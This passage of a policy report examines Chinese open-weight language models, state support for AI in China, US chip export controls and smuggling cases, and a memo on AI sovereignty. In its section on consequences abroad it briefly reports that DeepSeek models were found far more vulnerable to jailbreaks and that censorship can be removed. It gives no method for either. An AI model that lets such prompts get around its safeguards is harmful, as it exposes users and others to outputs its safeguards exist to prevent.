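DigiChina's most detailed evidence on what companies do comes from *Beyond DeepSeek*, its December 2025 brief with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The brief covers four model families, chosen from a field of more than a dozen Chinese developers (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). Its co-authors include Webster and two Stanford specialists in language models, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Christopher Manning.

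| Family | Developer | Parameters in largest model | Active for each token | Main strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 235 billion | 22 billion (9%) | 119 languages, plus images and audio |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, a startup funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer | 671 billion | 37 billion (6%) | Mathematics and step-by-step reasoning |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, a startup with money from Alibaba and Tencent | 1 trillion | 32 billion (3%) | Coding and using software tools |
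| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai, a startup from Tsinghua University with corporate and state investors | 355 billion | 32 billion (9%) | General use |

Alibaba was the only one of these four developers among the science ministry's first picks for the national AI team, and its assignment then was smart cities.

All four models in the table use a design called mixture of experts. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller networks, the "experts", in some of its layers, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so Qwen3's largest model needs about 44 billion operations, compared with about 470 billion for a dense model of the same size.

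The saving applies during both training and use, so it is especially valuable to companies that cannot buy enough advanced chips because of US export controls. It does not reduce memory needs, since the router may select any expert and the chips must therefore hold all 235 billion parameters. The French company Mistral had already used the design, which did not arise from chip limits. DeepSeek's version has many small experts, along with shared ones that process every token.

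The licenses let almost anyone use, change and redistribute the models. Moonshot requires the largest commercial users to credit Kimi. Earlier licenses were stricter. In 2024, for example, Alibaba limited some versions of Qwen2.5 to research.

### Downloads and rankings

The adoption figures come mainly from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, models from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of its downloads, and models from US developers made up 15.8%. In September 2025, Qwen passed Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. That month, 63% of new models made by modifying an existing one were based on a Chinese model.

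These numbers show that many developers work with Chinese models, but not that Chinese AI has more users. The gap in downloads is only 1.3 percentage points, and about two-thirds of downloads fall outside both countries' shares. One company's software may download the same model every day, while another company downloads it once and serves a million customers. The figures also exclude ChatGPT and other closed services. Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can run an open model privately, so no single source covers all use. They want researchers to study how organizations use the models.

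The 63% figure is also easy to misread. The brief's text calls these derivatives "Chinese", but the chart sorts them by where the base model came from, and the people who modified them could be anywhere. Even the base model can be ambiguous. DeepSeek, for instance, trained smaller versions of R1 on top of both Qwen and Llama.

The brief opens by claiming that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" in capabilities and adoption, but its detailed discussion puts them slightly behind the best closed models. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers, 22 Chinese open releases outranked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the top American open model, on December 4, 2025. Only three of those 22 beat gpt-oss-120b's score of 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines ten tests and appears in the same table. China's lead among open models therefore depended heavily on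 the measure, although its best model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was ahead of gpt-oss-120b on both.

### What the state contributed

DeepSeek is the brief's main evidence against the view that the Chinese state centrally directs AI development. The company grew out of a private hedge fund with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a symposium only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention.

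Baidu also seems to have embraced open source because of competition rather than official encouragement. The government had promoted open source since the 2017 plan, but Baidu's chief executive continued to praise closed models for years. The company opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, after rivals had succeeded with open ones.

The state still educated the engineers, funded public research and helped build computing centers. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this as creating favorable conditions more than directly subsidizing open-model developers, though some cities now offer aid to open-source projects. Government is also a customer, and by March 2025 at least 72 local agencies had reportedly installed versions of DeepSeek's models. Some labs are less independent than DeepSeek. Z.ai, for example, has state investors.

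*China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by MERICS, a German research institute on China, finds that state support is heaviest for chips, while Beijing leaves software frameworks to large technology companies. Support for chips in turn affects the models. In the 2026 DigiChina Forum, Charles Sun of Yale wrote that the finance ministry had proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Subsidies had reportedly halved power costs for some data centers with Chinese AI chips. Z.ai adapted its models to such chips because public contracts had come to require this in practice.

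Sun concludes that the state shapes conditions but does not tell companies which models to build or which chips to use. He is probably right about models, but the distinction matters less for chips, because a company that would lose its public contracts unless it supported domestic hardware has little choice.

The government can also withdraw its support. It began a harsh campaign against technology platforms in late 2020, and it has reportedly restricted travel by some DeepSeek executives. In 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign that the government would turn against open models, but they thought a serious AI accident might change this.

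### Consequences outside China

According to the brief's discussion of access, cheap and adequate models help poorer countries and American startups, and they reduce dependence on US companies. But they can create a new dependence if the user rents the model from a Chinese cloud provider. Huawei, for example, sells DeepSeek through its cloud service in South Africa.

The governance concerns are censorship and data. Chinese content rules influence how developers train their models, although users can remove much of the censorship fairly easily. Running a Chinese model on trusted servers avoids most of the data risk, but using the developer's own app may send data to China. The research found no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system.

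Safety is the third area. The US government's testing center found that DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as comparable American models. Because people everywhere use these models, the authors favor selective cooperation with Chinese labs, for instance on reporting incidents.

The last area is competition over openness. DeepSeek's success helped move US policymakers from worrying about open models to promoting them, though some of that shift had begun earlier. In August 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

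### A year later

The claim that China had caught up looks too strong for late 2026. In July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 to coincide with the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the launch alarmed policymakers in Washington. Even then, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference that Chinese models were "approaching the frontier" and closing the gap with American competitors, which implies that a gap remained. The best open-weight models are still Chinese, but some months behind the strongest American systems.

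Chinese models are less certain to stay open than they were when the brief came out. Xi endorsed open source again at the conference, but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted that larger models cost more to train, so companies need revenue, and that more capable models are riskier to release. She expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS pointed to media reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open models, a decision it has so far mostly left to the companies.

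## US technology restrictions and the choices of other countries

DigiChina explains Chinese rules clause by clause, but GTG has no similar project for American ones. Its people have given their views on US restrictions mostly in testimony, interviews, essays and conference reports.

### The chip controls since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses for sales to China of the fastest AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and it normally refused them. The same rules covered the machines Chinese factories need to make advanced chips and barred Americans from helping those factories without a license. The rules also applied to many chips from foreign factories, because almost every advanced factory uses American tools or software. Washington has since worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, according to American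 Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes US controls as expanding "in fits and starts". The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Commerce blocks sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate |
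| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| 2025 | The administration restricts Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, then reverses itself |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that he will license the H200, a much stronger chip |
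| November 2026 | Commerce restricts remote access to chips and repeals most of the Diffusion Rule |

The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Before then, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could often rent them in a data center abroad. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese parents. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting work among linked sites, and those already above it have 90 days to get a license.

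The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Most sales to American companies in those countries are exempt.

The H200 decision remains the most disputed step. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* counters that controls must balance the advantage they protect against the harm to American companies' position in world markets. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) thinks China's own curbs on rare earths frightened Washington into a truce. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are still off limits. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to write that restriction into law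 for at least 18 months and to tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

### Huawei, TikTok and investment

GTG seems to have published little on three other US measures. The Commerce Department put Huawei on its restricted list in 2019 and later cut it off from foreign chips made with American technology. DigiChina covered how this affected Chinese companies' thinking but did not cover the restrictions themselves in much detail. A 2024 law ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban, and in January 2026 ByteDance moved the business into a joint venture in which it keeps less than 20%. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have banned some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and required investors to report others. Reviews of inbound and outbound investment were on the agenda of GTG's first East Asia conference in 2022, according to the Stanford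 Cyber Policy Center, but GTG does not appear to have followed up with a study.

### Webster on self-reliance

Graham Webster gave his advice to Washington in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Webster, 2018). The commission advises Congress. Webster testified in a personal capacity, a year before DigiChina came to Stanford and four years before the chip controls.

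He told the commission that China's effort to build its own technology base could not be stopped, and that trying would be like "fighting gravity". One motive was security. Even before Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programs in 2013, Chinese commentators had named eight American companies, including Cisco, Intel and Microsoft, as "guardian warriors" with a deep presence in China's networks. The other was economic development, since rising wages and pollution made low-tech manufacturing unsustainable. Washington could influence how China pursued self-reliance, but foreign pressure to abandon a well-known plan would probably increase public support for it.

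The Commerce Department had just cut ZTE off from American components. Webster thought this had reinforced China's desire for domestic suppliers and made the United States look unreliable. Laskai and Toner also made the first point a year later.

In 2024 China's national chip fund began a new phase worth about $47.5 billion, according to an opinion article from the Daily Caller News Foundation. Webster had warned against being too impressed by such numbers, because state-directed research can be less efficient than market-based work.

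His recommendations were mostly about credibility. He argued that security restrictions should be clearly connected to security, and that reviews of Chinese investments should be as transparent as possible. He also said the government should "police practices, not peoples" and Congress should spend more on basic research. He warned against using law enforcement, including orders like the one against ZTE, as leverage in negotiations. If Bresnick is right about rare earths, the administration has since used the chip controls in much the same way.

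The testimony leaves open whether the 2022 controls were worthwhile. Controls can slow a rival's effort without stopping it, and a delay of a few years might matter a great deal in AI.

In his 2020 interview with the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, Webster called "AI arms race", "cyber authoritarianism" and "decoupling" caricatures, though he accepted that they could be useful in debate. American startups that build on Chinese open-weight models, for example, do not fit "arms race" or "decoupling" very well.

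### Kahl on the race

Colin Kahl objects to the idea that there is only one AI race. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which he wrote with Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, lists five: races to innovate, to bring AI into national security agencies, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the technology other countries use, plus a race to the bottom, which he thinks both sides should avoid. His January 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *The Myth of the AI Race*, criticizes the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line. Andrew Grotto has made a similar point by comparing the competition to a decathlon.

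Kahl explained his view at more length in a podcast with Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025). He put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, and Chinese chips years behind. About 75% of the world's high-end AI computing power, he said, was in the United States or controlled by American companies, while China had about 15%. He thought China was either much closer or ahead in most of the other races.

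He rejected the hope that competition might bring down the Chinese Communist Party, calling a policy based on that hope infeasible and probably reckless. He wants the United States to stay secure, prosperous and in control of its own future while accepting that China is "not going anywhere".

Kahl and Webster agree that Washington cannot make China give up, but they differ mainly in emphasis. Kahl describes a struggle for relative advantage, some of it zero-sum, and worries that Chinese models will spread the Chinese Communist Party's values. Webster told Congress's advisers that "not every Chinese achievement is a U.S. loss" and focused on how poorly justified restrictions damage American credibility.

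### Did the controls help China's suppliers?

Philip Wong, a Stanford professor of electrical engineering, thinks the chip controls have backfired. He made this argument in spring 2026 at a conference of the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, which is separate from GTG. Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment used to have few customers because Chinese factories could buy better American machines. Once the controls cut off those machines, the factories had to buy from Chinese suppliers, and their orders helped those suppliers improve "much more quickly than before". Wong would rather the United States work on advancing its own technology faster.

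According to Stanford University's account, other speakers thought this drawback might be tolerable if the controls let the United States reach certain capabilities first, as it had with Anthropic's Mythos model.

The production figures favor Wong's critics for now. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports strict controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, at most about 2% of the roughly 6.89 million on the American side. But Wong was talking about the companies that make chipmaking machines, which could be learning quickly while chip output stays low. If he is right, their progress should show up in chip output over several years.

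Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese labs' lack of computing power to limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Paul Triolo, one of DigiChina's early translators, objects in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* (Triolo) that controls meant for a few critical technologies have spread to large parts of the chip industry. He did not write the paper for GTG.

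### What the neighbors think

GTG's annual East Asia conference gives it the perspective of countries affected by the controls. CISAC lists speakers from Intel, Tokyo Electron and Samsung on the 2024 program. The report on the fourth conference, held on November 6, 2025, attributes nearly every opinion to a named speaker, so most of what follows reflects the panelists' views, not GTG's.

In South Korea, the debate was over whether to build national frontier models. Sejin Kim of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation said the question had become more pressing because the government had to divide chips from a new Nvidia deal between startups and established companies. Ahram Moon, of a Korean government research institute, said officials care so much about AI because they hope it will close the gap between Korea's highly productive technology sector and the rest of its economy.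 As the Nvidia deal shows, Korea would still need American chips to train a national model.

Korea is also hedging. Suh-Yong Chung of Korea University said the government wanted enough flexibility to manage tensions with China and to let Korean companies adapt to export controls. Those companies had invested an estimated $64 billion in the United States and planned to invest another $100 billion.

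Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's AI servers as well as the most advanced chips. Jeremy Chang, who runs a Taiwanese research institute, said Taiwan had built its chip industry around American customers largely for security, after losing diplomatic relations with Washington in the 1970s. Many Taiwanese call the industry a "Silicon Shield" because it gives other countries a strong interest in protecting the island. But the United States and Japan now want more factories at home, which weakens the shield, and Taiwan's government is looking for other ways to tie its allies' interests to the island's.

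Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo said Japan considered the current export controls "acceptable although not ideal". Japanese companies could concentrate on other products and sell their advanced equipment to South Korea and Taiwan. He warned that broader US requirements on materials and equipment would make this harder. The bills McGuire expects Congress to pass would tighten equipment controls further. Suzuki also thought China had more leverage through rare earths, which it had used against Japan in 2010.

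Kahl chaired the panel on computing power. Stanford University's *4th Annual Geopolitics of Technology in East Asia* (2025) lists why Trump reversed his position on the H20 chip as a question for the panel, but van Draanen Glismann and colleagues record no answer. There is no public sign yet of a fifth conference in 2026.

### Smuggling on the scale of a data center

At the same conference, Kahl said that smuggling enough chips to equip an AI data center was already difficult and would become harder as data centers grew, although preventing evasion required constant vigilance. A year later, on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls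 (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. In November 2023, weeks after the Commerce Department barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then won Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without licenses because Megaspeed was formally a Singapore company. At roughly $40,000 each, $2 billion would buy 50,000 chips, enough for a large data center. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

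This doesn't quite disprove Kahl's remark. Nobody outside the investigations knows how many of Megaspeed's chips reached China, and Huang gave senators no clear number. Some chips may have stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese companies to use over the internet. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman cited reports of such use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A company that rents chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them, so smuggling could be as hard as Kahl thought while Chinese developers still got the computing power.

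There is also some evidence of large physical shipments. The Daily Caller News Foundation article describes a 2026 case in which US prosecutors accused three people of ordering roughly 750 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 6,000 chips, enough to fill a modest data center but not one of the largest. The November rule should make renting harder, but it could make smuggling more attractive.

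### The AI sovereignty memo

GTG and Carnegie published a memo after their June 2026 workshop on AI sovereignty, and the full text is available from Stanford University. The memo combines the two organizations' research with the discussion at the workshop. Unlike the conference report, it does not identify who held which view, so its conclusions are best read as the organizers'.

GTG and Carnegie think few countries want to make everything themselves, which most people consider unfeasible. Governments want to depend less on the United States and China, and they fear that foreign companies will extract their data and resources while leaving little value behind. They also want models suited to local languages and needs. GTG and Carnegie suggest that "AI agency", the ability to make choices in the national interest, would be a better name for this goal.

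In 2026 the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. The episode drew attention to the model's dangerous capabilities, but the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington had a "kill switch". According to the memo, being cut off is a more immediate worry for many governments than rogue AI or biological weapons.

Countries can protect themselves by having something AI companies need, such as critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market or valuable local data. But a government may be able to use that leverage only once, because those companies will then look elsewhere. Middle powers could also pool their purchasing to support a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware. They would have to agree on standards first, and Washington might undermine the effort by making deals with individual members.

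If open models keep up with those of the leading labs, many countries can manage with "good enough" AI and need the best American models only for a few specialized tasks. If the leading labs pull far ahead, those models could become central to the world economy, and Washington would have much more bargaining power.

GTG and Carnegie see an opportunity for a bargain in either case. The United States would guarantee a country access to its most advanced models, and the country would make safety and security commitments in return. The memo raises several objections to its own proposal:

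- Many governments do not consider the United States a reliable long-term partner, so they may not believe the guarantee.
- The bargain works best with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It is unclear what poorer countries could offer.
- Commitments about catastrophic risks mean little to governments that are more worried about jobs and development.
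- The US government may lack the capacity to carry out such a complex policy. Its lending and export-finance agencies are hard to use for this purpose.

Trust looks like the most serious problem. Five months after the workshop, Commerce added Brazil, one of the memo's examples of a promising partner, to the countries that need licenses for advanced chips. Commerce had reasons to worry that chips would be diverted, but Brazilian officials could easily take the rule as proof that access to American technology is never assured. The organizers leave open how to make a guarantee last from one administration to the next, and without an answer it is hard to see why a country would give up much for one.

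### Effect on policy

GTG has good access to policymakers. Stanford University's *DAY TWO* (2024), the program for the second day of the third East Asia conference, lists a conversation between Grotto and Matthew Borman, then a senior Commerce official for export controls. Webster gave testimony to a commission that reports to Congress. But neither the conversation nor the testimony is evidence that anyone changed a rule as a result, and several US decisions since 2018 have gone against Webster's advice.

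The November 2026 rule addresses a problem that people at GTG have discussed, but nothing public connects the program to the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.
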